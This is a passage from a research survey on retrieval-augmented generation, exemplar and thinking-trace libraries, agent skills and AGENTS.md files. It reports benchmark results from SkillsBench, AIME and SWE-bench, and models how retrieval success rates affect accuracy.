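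The same group had earlier reached 90.2% on MedQA with GPT-4 and a method called Medprompt, which retrieves solved exam questions similar to the new one from a library. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in this library, and the researchers discarded any that led to a different answer from the official one. The remaining explanations were more detailed than ones by human experts and worked better as exemplars. So a checked library can consist largely of text written by a model, provided that the check relies on something outside the model. Here the check covered only the answers, so an explanation that reached the right answer by bad reasoning could still pass.

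Reasoning models still benefit from exemplars on some tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 study of Amazon reviews, the full DeepSeek-R1 model sorted reviews into five levels of sentiment. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no exemplars to 91.3% with 30. The apparent conflict with Guo and colleagues' advice comes from the difference in task. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't work out by reasoning alone where a particular set of labels separates "positive" from "very positive". Labelled exemplars show where that boundary is, while a model writing its own exemplars can only guess. The same presumably applies to a company's report format or a hospital's coding rules.

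The model may also need help using an exemplar. In *Schema for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models one exemplar each for multiple-choice questions on science, statistics and finance. On science, showing the exemplar's reasoning as well as its answer made little difference to accuracy (46.1% and 45.5%). Accuracy rose to 51.0% when the model first drew up a general method from the question and the exemplar and then followed it. The gain was largest when the exemplar was almost identical to the question. GPT-4o wrote the exemplars, so the study doesn't show whether checked exemplars would have done better.

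### Retrieving another model's thinking

A library can also store thinking traces, which record the reasoning a model wrote out on the way to a solution, including false starts. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, built one from the traces of an older Google model, Gemini-2-thinking, on about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. For every new question, the system retrieved three pieces of these traces and gave them to a different model.

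They removed problems that overlapped with their tests, then measured accuracy on the 60 questions in the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a US mathematics competition.

| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 85.0% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GitHub | 91.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| Finished solutions | 81.7% | 83.3% | 68.3% |
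| Thinking traces, in chunks | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Traces rewritten as likely mistakes and checks | 93.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| Traces condensed to their main ideas | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The finished solutions came from the same model and the same problems as the traces, so the comparison is fair. Traces were better for all three models, and finished solutions lowered GPT-5's score. A solution shows the steps that worked, while a trace may also show why the model chose them and what went wrong first. On graduate-level science questions and programming tasks, the differences were smaller, and Gemini did better with finished solutions. In programming, it scored 56.4% with solutions and 48.0% with traces.

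GPT-5's gain of 5 points from traces is weak evidence because it amounts to only three questions, and the model gained just as much from passages retrieved from GitHub. Gemini's gain amounts to sixteen questions and is much less likely to be due to chance. But some of it may come from finishing within the researchers' limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. On one question that they describe in detail, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval stopped mid-sentence, while seven of eight were correct with the list of likely mistakes.

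Smaller models gained as well. On MATH, traces rewritten as short step-by-step procedures raised Qwen2.5-32B from 73.6% to 80.4%, and three other models by 7.6 to 13.6 points. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding that retrieved exemplars do not help Qwen2.5 on the same dataset. The procedures may be more useful than ordinary solutions, and the library is far larger than the MATH training set. But each procedure ends with its answer in a box, so some of the gain could be the formatting effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

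Unlike self-written exemplars, retrieved traces do not come from the model that answers, so they can contain methods it would not have produced. They also draw on a great deal of computation done in advance. Because that computation was already done, Arabzadeh and colleagues spent only about $65 on rewriting the whole collection in three ways.

The effect of the traces depends heavily on which model writes them. Traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the same problems lowered Gemini's AIME score from 53.3% to 45.0%. On the science questions, they lowered GPT-5's score from 83.8% to 52.0%, while traces by Gemini-2-thinking raised it slightly, to 84.8%. Capable models wrote all of these traces for the same set of problems, so neither the writing model's general ability nor the choice of problems reliably predicts whether a trace will help. Anyone building such a library would need to test it with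 the model that will use it.

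## Can an agent write the instructions it needs, or must experts supply them?

An agent that writes its own instructions from memory usually does about as well as it would without any, and sometimes worse. Instructions that experts wrote and checked help much more. But agents have written instructions about as good as the experts' when they could look up sources and test their drafts, so experts don't have to write every set.

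### How an agent loads a skill

A skill is a folder. Its one required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, and the instructions follow. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads a skill in stages:

1. When a session starts, the agent's prompt receives the name and description of every installed skill.
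2. If a description seems to match the task, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and reads the instructions.
3. If the instructions refer to other files, the agent opens the ones it needs.

Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDFs. The directions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the agent reads only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a script that lists a PDF's form fields, and the agent can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its prompt.

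Loading skills in stages keeps the prompt short. But the agent chooses which skills to read based on brief descriptions, so it may never open a good skill whose description is unclear. Ordinary RAG instead adds the retrieved passage to the prompt automatically.

### What expert-written skills add

SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, runs the same tasks with and without skills. The mid-2026 version has 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Automatic tests decide whether the agent passes. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and files. Each configuration attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, for a total of 9,396 attempts.

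With curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Because a configuration that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain,

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ the pass rate with them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g is 0.197/0.532, or 37%. In other words, the skills removed 37% of its failures. The average over all configurations was 25.5%.

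The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues attribute this to how well the models' training covers each field. On the flood-risk task, where the skill names the right statistical distribution, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Without skills, no configuration passed a task that involved comparing hedge funds' holdings using their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. With a skill that explains where to find the filings and how to read them, the pass rate was 68.5%.

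Results were also worse with expert-written skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, though the largest drop was only 7.4 points. In some of these cases, the skill called for a more elaborate method than the task needed, or replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by default. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points on average, while those with short or medium-length instructions gained about 20. Five tasks is a small sample, but there is no sign that more thorough documentation makes a better skill.

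### When agents write the skills

Li and colleagues had three of the configurations write their own skills, using two sessions for each task. In the first session, a "creator" agent received the task and an Anthropic skill on how to write skills, but not the task's curated skills. They prompted it to write reusable instructions and not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh "solver" agent attempted the task with the new skills but without the creator's reasoning.

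| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. Of each agent's 261 attempts with self-written skills, 3 were missing from the results for Claude Code, 3 for Codex and 8 for Gemini CLI. Even if all of these counted as failures, they would explain only about 1 point of the loss for Claude Code and Codex and 3 points for Gemini CLI.

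To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read the records of attempts where the results differed most between conditions. They found several causes:

- **Skills that the solver never found.** In 10 of 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened, listed or mentioned the self-written skills. The harnesses have a built-in way of showing curated skills to the agent, which evidently did not work for these.
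- **Effort spent on writing.** In the Claude Code runs, the creator and solver shared a single attempt. One task was to export a 3D model in the OBJ format. The creator made a correct file and checked it, but saved it only in a temporary folder, since its instructions were not to solve the task. The attempt ended before the solver had produced anything. Claude Code passed this task both without skills and with the curated ones.
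- **Confident mistakes.** With the 3D-scan skill that assumed millimetres, the solver ran the supplied script without questioning the conversion, in both attempts, and got every other step right. The curated skill for that task warned against assuming millimetres. On a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the self-written skill left out a cross-check that the curated one included, and its own limits were too loose to flag an implausible result.

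These causes don't fully explain the results. A skill that the solver never opens can't mislead it. Codex and Gemini CLI also wrote their skills in advance, so the writing took no effort away from the solver. Yet these two configurations lost more than Claude Code did. Much of their loss may come from bad advice in attempts that nobody audited, or from some other difference between the runs. Because Li and colleagues chose extreme cases to audit, the audit can't show how common each cause was.

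The clearest success among the self-written skills was suspect too. The task was to fix a web application's unstable layout. The creator had access to the application, and its skill named the faulty components and listed every page element the tests would check. The solver passed with this skill but failed with the curated one, which gave general guidance and measuring tools. However, a skill like the creator's is an answer key for one task and would be little use for fixing another application.

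The February 2026 version of SkillsBench used a simpler procedure and found a much smaller loss. The agent wrote down relevant know-how and then solved the task in the same session, so it didn't have to search for what it had written. Across the five configurations tested this way, the pass rate fell by 1.3 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. Curated skills added 16.2 points on average in that version, about the same as in the later one.

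The two versions also used different models and partly different tasks, so the larger loss in mid-2026 doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing skills. The February figure is probably a better measure of the value of the content in self-written skills, because it didn't involve discovery. It is also near zero, as one would expect if the agent mostly wrote down what it already knew. Some of the advice was too vague to change anything, such as "use pandas for data processing", which names a Python library without explaining what to do with it.

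*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) also supports this conclusion, using 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations. It put model-written skills directly in the prompt, so here again the models did not have to find them. The skills produced no significant gain over the task description alone, and a control text of the same length did about as well as the full skill.

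### Do the curated skills give away the answer?

Curated skills might do well because they fit the benchmark's tasks unusually closely. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* raises this objection with a SkillsBench task about finding flood days at US river stations. The task comes with three skills that leave little for an agent to work out if it follows them all. One explains how to download water levels from the US Geological Survey, another gives the exact web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting flood days.

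*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, gives another example. The skill for the hedge-fund task included a script for comparing holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3", the two quarters in the question. In every case the reviewers examined, the same person had submitted both the task and the skill. The reviewers suggest having one person write the task and another write the skill from only a general description of the work.

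Li and colleagues' vetting guards against this. The task instructions never mention which skill to use, and the automatic checks reject any skill that contains the task's file names, unexplained constants from its solution, the exact commands of the reference solution or the expected output.

These checks can stop a skill from stating the answer, but they are less suited to catching skills that closely fit the task, such as a set of general instructions that together cover every step. The three flood-day skills can work together as a plan even if none of them contains an answer.

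The choice of tasks also favours curated skills. Reviewers rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference and tasks that agents could solve without guidance. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to study skills, but the 16.6-point average gain therefore doesn't apply to professional work in general. In practice, an agent also has to find the right skill, and most of the benefit disappears when it must search a large collection that contains no skill made for the task.

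Even so, the self-written skills didn't help on the same tasks. The experts seem to have contributed material like that in the flood-day skills, which contain an address, a data format and some working code. An agent might be able to find all of these for itself if it could search for them.

### Agents that look things up or test their drafts

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches documentation, code repositories and the web for information about a task, then writes skills from what it finds. The system also writes practice tests based on facts from these sources, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. If the skills fail these tests, it revises them for up to three rounds. It is never shown the benchmark's own tests, and a filter keeps the benchmark's name out of its searches. The table shows pass rates on SkillsBench tasks.

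| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Self-written in one pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Self-written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| Written by OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Written by people | 44.5% | 44.8% |

OpenSkill came within 3 points of the human-written skills for both models. It looks things up and tests its drafts, so the overall scores don't show how much each step contributed.

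The table also conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, since skills written without outside sources helped in three of the four cases. Noise may explain part of the conflict. In *VISE*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) also tested the skill-creator on SkillsBench and got an average score of 37.7 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for no skills. But they ran each condition twice, and the two runs differed by more than 8 points in both conditions. On altered versions of the tasks, with different data, formats or requirements, the scores were almost equal, at 41.8 with self-written skills and 41.1 without. Together, these studies suggest that skills written from memory have an average effect near zero, though the effect varies with the model and the procedure.

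Other studies also find that revision matters. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), a skill from an adapted skill-creator scored 33.9%, close to the score with no skills, while human-curated skills scored 43.6%. SkillEvolver's own method scored 48.2% before revision, and after one revision its skills matched or beat the human-curated ones on 62 of 83 tasks. The human-curated skills stayed ahead mainly on tasks with specialised notation or conventions. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-created skills did better than no skills but worse than human-written ones.

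*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score. One model writes a skill and tries it on the task, while a second model, which can't see the skill, writes tests for the output and explains any failures. When the output passes these tests, the system runs the benchmark's hidden tests, which it can do up to five times, and receives only a pass or fail result. The resulting skills raised the pass rate from 30.6% to 71.1%, above the rate with human-curated skills. Most of the gain depended on the second model. Without it, the pass rate was 41.1%, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field.

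The comparison with experts is uneven because the system could keep revising a skill until it passed the same task the benchmark would score. It also had some expert help. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the released version of CoEvoSkills includes a background document for each task, written and audited by the CoEvoSkills researchers. These documents are not part of SkillsBench.

Skills that a system revises on one task may not carry over to similar ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, skills from CoEvoSkills scored 49.4 on the original tasks but only 36.6 on altered versions, which was worse than using no skills. Skills from four other revision methods still scored between 54 and 59 on the altered tasks, so this failure isn't inevitable. A company that wants an agent to write skills for its library should therefore test each skill, including those the agent distils from its own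 successful runs, on tasks the agent hasn't seen.

### Instruction files for code repositories

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the repository (the folder that holds the project's code and documentation). The harness loads this file automatically. Several coding agents have a command that reads the repository and writes the file, and their makers encourage developers to keep such a file.

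*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which is based on real bug reports in popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file from its developers, so the researchers collected another 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that did. Four models attempted each task once with no file and once with a file generated by the agent's built-in command. On the second set, the models also attempted the tasks with the developers' file.

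| Model, on the 138 new tasks | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on the new tasks, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.21). The only significant difference in success was that developers' files did about 4 points better than model-written ones (p = 0.038). That result is fairly weak, because it is one of four comparisons and would not survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. An earlier version of the study's abstract included the claim that instruction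 files tend to reduce success, but the latest version does not.

The effect on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. All three increases were significant.

A smaller study, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no clear effect on success. It tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with three attempts per task. Claude Code's pass rate rose from 53.3% without the developers' context file to 55.6% with it, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, so it is only weak evidence that the files make no difference.

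The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran agents on 124 code changes from 10 repositories. With an AGENTS.md file, the median running time was 28.6% lower and the agents produced 16.6% less output. Gloaguen and colleagues instead measured average cost, which also includes the text that the model reads. This difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement, but they also found that agents took more steps with a file, so the two studies seem to conflict. The effect may depend on what the files contain.

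### Why a summary of the repository adds so little

Like a self-written background passage, an instruction file that an agent writes can't add facts from outside its sources, here the agent's weights and the repository, so an agent with the same repository could in principle find everything in the file by reading. The file could still save time by directing the agent to the relevant code. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by counting the steps an agent took before it opened any of the files that the real fix had changed. Nearly all the instruction files written by three of the four models contained an overview of the repository, but the overviews did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it although its text was already in the prompt.

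The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code. GPT-5.2 wrote 22% more reasoning on SWE-bench Lite when given a model-written file. This extra work raised the cost, but the agents didn't solve more of the tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted the rest of the documentation from the repositories after the model had written its file. In three agents tested this way, model-written files improved performance by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. The files held information that the agent could no longer find elsewhere. This may explain why some developers find such files helpful, since many small projects have little documentation.

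Instructions can sometimes help even when the agent could have read the same information itself. Liu and colleagues' method compares a skill's instructions with the source code of its scripts and corrects whatever is missing or wrong. For example, a skill for counting objects in a video originally gave only general advice to inspect the scripts. The revised version stated what inputs the counting script needed and told the agent to read the count the script printed for each frame. Across two benchmarks, average success rates were 9 to 13 points higher when revision included this comparison with the source code than when it didn't. The precise instructions saved the agent from having to work out how to use the scripts, which a general overview of a repository doesn't do.

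The most useful instructions are probably those that prevent a reasonable mistake. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of Kubo, a Go project whose file tells agents to build with "make build" instead of the usual "go build", because only "make build" adds some settings that the program needs. An experienced Go programmer could easily use the wrong command. In Khatri's study, one project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and the warning did not make the agent's code more likely to be correct.

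## How much does correctness depend on retrieving the right item?

A checked library helps only if the system finds a suitable item and the model uses it. For systems that search once and answer from the results, the final score can change almost point for point with the retriever's success rate. Agents that can search again may depend less on any one search, but they often leave good instructions unread.

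### A break-even point for retrieval

A simple model shows how often a retriever has to succeed to be worth using. The numbers in it are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Let

- r be the chance that the system retrieves a usable item,
- a be the model's accuracy when it does,
- b be its accuracy when it doesn't, and
- c be its accuracy with no added context.

With retrieval, the average accuracy is r × a + (1 − r) × b. Retrieval pays when this is higher than c, which means

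r > (c − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a system answers correctly 85% of the time when it retrieves a usable item (a), 30% when it doesn't find one (b), and 45% without retrieval (c). Retrieval then improves accuracy only if the system finds a usable item more than 0.15/0.55, or about 27%, of the time. If it finds one half the time, it scores 57.5%, which is 12.5 points better than no retrieval. If it finds one a fifth of the time, it scores 41% and would do better without retrieval.

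The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a useless item does. If the reader ignored useless items, b would equal c, and any success rate above zero would make retrieval worthwhile. If useless items misled the reader so badly that b was 0.10, the retriever would have to succeed 47% of the time.

The same inequality works for self-written context, with r as the chance that the text is right. But a model mostly writes correct text on subjects where it could have answered correctly anyway. Let c₁ be its unaided accuracy on the questions where its text would be right, and c₀ its unaided accuracy on the others. The gain from adding the text is

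r × (a − c₁) − (1 − r) × (c₀ − b)

Suppose the text is right half the time, c₁ is 0.80 and c₀ is 0.10, so unaided accuracy is still 0.45. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.05, the gain is zero, because the right text adds 5 points on questions the model mostly answered correctly without it, and the wrong text takes 5 points off questions it mostly got wrong. This may be why skills that agents write from memory have an average effect near zero. A retriever's successes depend much less on what the model already knows, so c₁ might be only 0.45, and the right text would then raise accuracy on those questions by 40 points.

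### Passages that look relevant

How low b falls depends on what the retriever returns when it fails. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure how distracting an irrelevant passage is. They prompt the model to answer a question from a passage, or to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. They define the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage as 1 minus the probability that the model declines.

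One of their examples pairs the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" with a passage that gives the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son. A model could easily answer with the son's birth year, because the passage contains the right surname and a date of birth. A random passage about volcanoes wouldn't contain a birth date to copy.

The distracting effect of irrelevant passages was measured in seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Irrelevant passages were more distracting the higher they ranked in the search results, and adding a reranker made those in the top five even more distracting. An irrelevant passage ranks high because it looks relevant, which also tends to mislead the model answering the question. Highly distracting passages reduced accuracy even when the prompt also contained the right passage.

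For the same reason, the irrelevant results of strong retrievers are more distracting than those of weak ones, so a better retriever can raise r while lowering b. If r rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example above and b fell from 0.30 to 0.20, accuracy would rise only from 57.5% to 59%, compared with 63% if b stayed the same. Training the reader can help. Amiraz and colleagues trained a model on highly distracting passages, and its accuracy was up to 7.5% higher than after training on ordinary search results.

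Random passages seem to do much less harm. A 2024 study by Cuconasu and others found that they could improve answers, but Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) report in *The Recall Trap* that later work attributed the improvement to an experimental artefact.

Retrieval can hurt even models that reason before answering. Tang, Guo and Ni (2025), in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave four such models five Wikipedia passages per question, retrieved with BM25. They scored answers by how closely the words matched the right answer, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 27.4 without passages to 32.5 with them, but its score on one group of questions that require linking facts from several articles fell from 40.0 to 30.7. The inequality predicts harm in such a case, because the model did fairly well without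 passages and a single search probably missed some of the articles. The larger Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 2.2 points on the same questions.

Tang and colleagues then moved the passages out of the prompt and into the model's thinking, along with instructions on how to use them. Qwen3-8B's score on the linked questions rose from 30.7 to 53.3. Adding the instructions to the thinking but leaving the passages in the prompt gave 47.5, so most of the gain came from the instructions. When all the passages were relevant, the move made little difference to the larger models, so for them the method mainly raises b.

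### Questions that need several passages

If a question needs n passages and the retriever finds each one independently with probability p, the chance of finding them all is pⁿ. With p at 0.7, that is 49% for two passages and 24% for four. The chance for four is below the 27% threshold in the example, even though the retriever finds most of the needed passages on average.

Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effects of missing passages and distractors using MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer. The model's answers improved as they added the necessary passages one at a time. When all of these passages were in the prompt, adding one distractor cut performance by more than 26% on two-step questions, 13.5% on three-step questions and 14.4% on four-step questions. Adding a second distractor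 reduced performance further.

Retrieving fewer passages removes distractors, but it can also remove necessary evidence. Iratni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict how many steps a question takes, and retrieved only that many passages. On MuSiQue, with a search by embeddings, 12.4% of answers were exactly right, compared with 14.1% when they always retrieved five passages. Using the true number of steps gave only 12.8%, because the necessary passages often ranked below the cut-off. Retrieving a longer list and having a language model choose which passages to keep worked better, at 15.3%.

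Flan-T5-XL, an old model, generated the final answers in these tests. A current model might be less affected by distractors, but it still could not use a passage that the system had dropped.

### Copies, paraphrases and different documents

A search often returns several passages with much the same content. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested whether repetition helps, using questions about 100 invented events. Without documents, their four models answered at most 4% of the questions correctly. Each question had documents in five genres, including encyclopedia entries, news and social media posts. GPT-4o had already found the answer from each document on its own. These are the results for two of the models on 1,900 questions:

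| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of it | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five from different genres | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases made no significant difference, while documents from different genres added 15.2 and 11.2 points. On 252 questions whose documents never stated the answer in the expected words, Llama's accuracy also rose, from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five different ones.

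The gain that Ross and colleagues attribute to diversity itself may come largely from including one document that is easy to use. Llama scored 84.6% with a single encyclopedia entry and only 61.9% with a single social media post, and a set with all five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry. Gemma scored higher with an encyclopedia entry alone (82.4%) than with all five documents. The two comparisons used slightly different sets of questions, so this evidence is rough.

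Replacing a document with one model-written paraphrase lowered Llama's accuracy from 72.6% to 66.9%, and using five paraphrases only restored it to about the original level. A library of self-generated notes would therefore probably gain little from storing many rewritten versions of the same note.

In code repair, more varied context sometimes led to fewer fixes. Adkins and Trapaidze gave models a bug report and 12 pieces of code from the project, and the models had to write a fix without looking at anything else. When the selection was limited to one piece per file, the file that needed repair appeared in 87.8% of the prompts, compared with 80.6% without the limit. But OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol fixed 39.2% of the bugs with the limit, compared with 46.8% without it.

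The setting spread the 12 pieces over about 12 files instead of about five. The right file was more likely to appear, but often without the lines that needed changing, which still counts as a success when recall is measured by file. Most of the extra files were also irrelevant, whereas all of Ross and colleagues' documents contained the answer. The effect depends on the system. The setting helped by 3.2 points with BM25, but Adkins and Trapaidze detected no effect when agents could open files themselves.

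### Changing only the retriever

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, compared retrievers with the same reader model, Qwen3.6-27B, which answered from the top five chunks. Their 500 questions concern a fictional company whose documents include emails, chat threads and support tickets. They enlarged the collection in steps from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, keeping the relevant documents and a set of misleading look-alikes the same. The scores, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness.

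| Documents in the collection | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

Switching retrievers changed the score by 17 to 21 points. BM25's score fell 24 points with a larger collection, even though that collection still contained all the needed documents.

For the smallest collection, Wang and colleagues also report recall, the share of the needed documents that each system retrieved. Recall was 90.3% for BM25 and 73.4% for embeddings. The final score was about 15 points below recall for both, and 12 to 16 points below for three systems that organise the documents as graphs. A one-point difference in recall therefore corresponded to a difference of about one point in the final score. In the break-even model, a − b was close to 1, as expected when the reader can't know anything about the company without its documents.

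Word matching doesn't always outperform embedding models. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested research agents on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Replacing BM25, a word-matching method, with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%. The embedding model in Wang and colleagues' tests was much smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters.

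Document length and query style can also affect how well word matching works. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that indexing only the first 512 tokens of each BrowseComp-Plus document nearly doubled an agent's accuracy with BM25, so long documents had been hurting word matching. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 beat embeddings for research agents, which the study attributes partly to its agents searching with keywords instead of sentences.

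For coding agents, the choice of retriever may hardly matter. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gave an agent 96 tasks and measured how often it edited exactly the right files. With the same language model, that rate varied by only about 4 percentage points whether the agent used plain text search, a word index or an embedding index. On 30 of the tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% across four set-ups with three different language models. When a search fails, such an agent can try another or follow a reference in a file it has opened. The agents in BrowseComp-Plus could also search repeatedly, but finding a web page among 100,000 unrelated ones is probably harder than finding a file in one project.

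### Searching through 34,000 skills

Skills add another step, because an agent that has found a skill still has to decide to read it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* separates these steps with 84 tasks from SkillsBench and a collection of 34,198 skills from open-source repositories. Each agent attempted every task three times under six conditions:

1. **Forced.** The agent has the task's curated skills and must load all of them.
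2. **Free choice.** The agent has the same skills and decides for itself which to load.
3. **Distractors.** Other skills from the large collection bring the total to five.
4. **Search, curated skills included.** The agent searches the large collection, which now also contains the curated skills, and takes five.
5. **Search, curated skills excluded.** The agent searches the large collection alone.
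6. **No skills.**

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Free choice | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Distractors | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Search, curated skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Search, curated skills excluded | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude lost the first 4.2 points because it left good skills unread. When it was free to choose which skills to load, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49% of runs, even though no others were available. Adding distractors lowered its score by another 7.7 points and reduced the share of runs that loaded all the curated skills to 31%. SkillsBench tasks have two to three skills on average, so a couple of distractors were typically enough to cause these drops. A related skill can look as promising as the right one from its description alone.

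Having to search lowered performance by another 3.4 points. In the best search method, the agent wrote its own queries, inspected the results and combined word matching with embeddings. The top five results included 65.5% of the curated skills. A single embedding search with the task description found 47.0%, and an agent using word matching alone found 26.6%. Word matching probably did badly because the names and descriptions of skills contain few words.

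Removing the curated skills from the collection lowered the pass rate by a final 1.7 points. Claude then loaded a skill in only 16% of its runs, and its pass rate was 3.0 points higher than with no skills.

Forced loading had added 20.0 points, and Claude lost 11.9 of these when it chose which skills to load, although every curated skill was still available. Choosing badly therefore removed more points than failing to find the skills. This comparison depends on the order of the steps, because search failures could have removed more points if that step had come first.

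The break-even model fits these results if it accounts for the distractors. Let r be the search's recall (0.655) and b be the pass rate when the collection contained no curated skills (38.4%). For a search that can find the curated skills, the model predicts a pass rate of 49.5% if a is the pass rate with forced loading (55.4%), and 41.7% if a is the pass rate with distractors present (43.5%). The actual pass rate was 40.1%.

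A third model, Kimi K2.5, did about as well with forced loading (38.5%) as with free choice (38.9%). It fell to 33.5% when it had to search and to 19.8% when the curated skills were removed, compared with 21.8% with no skills at all. Without the curated skills, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points below their baselines. These gaps are only about five and two runs out of 252 and could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence for the study's conclusion that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. It is safer to conclude that skills made for other purposes gave these two models no measurable benefit on SkillsBench.

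The same collection was more useful on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills of its own. Retrieved skills raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. The collection evidently covered Terminal-Bench better than SkillsBench. When GPT-5.4 rated how well the retrieved skills covered each task from 1 to 5, the average was about 4.0 on Terminal-Bench, but only 3.3 to 3.5 on SkillsBench without the curated skills. The agents used the skills as they found them in these tests, and adapting a skill to the task first can recover some of the loss.

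### Relevant skills that don't do the job

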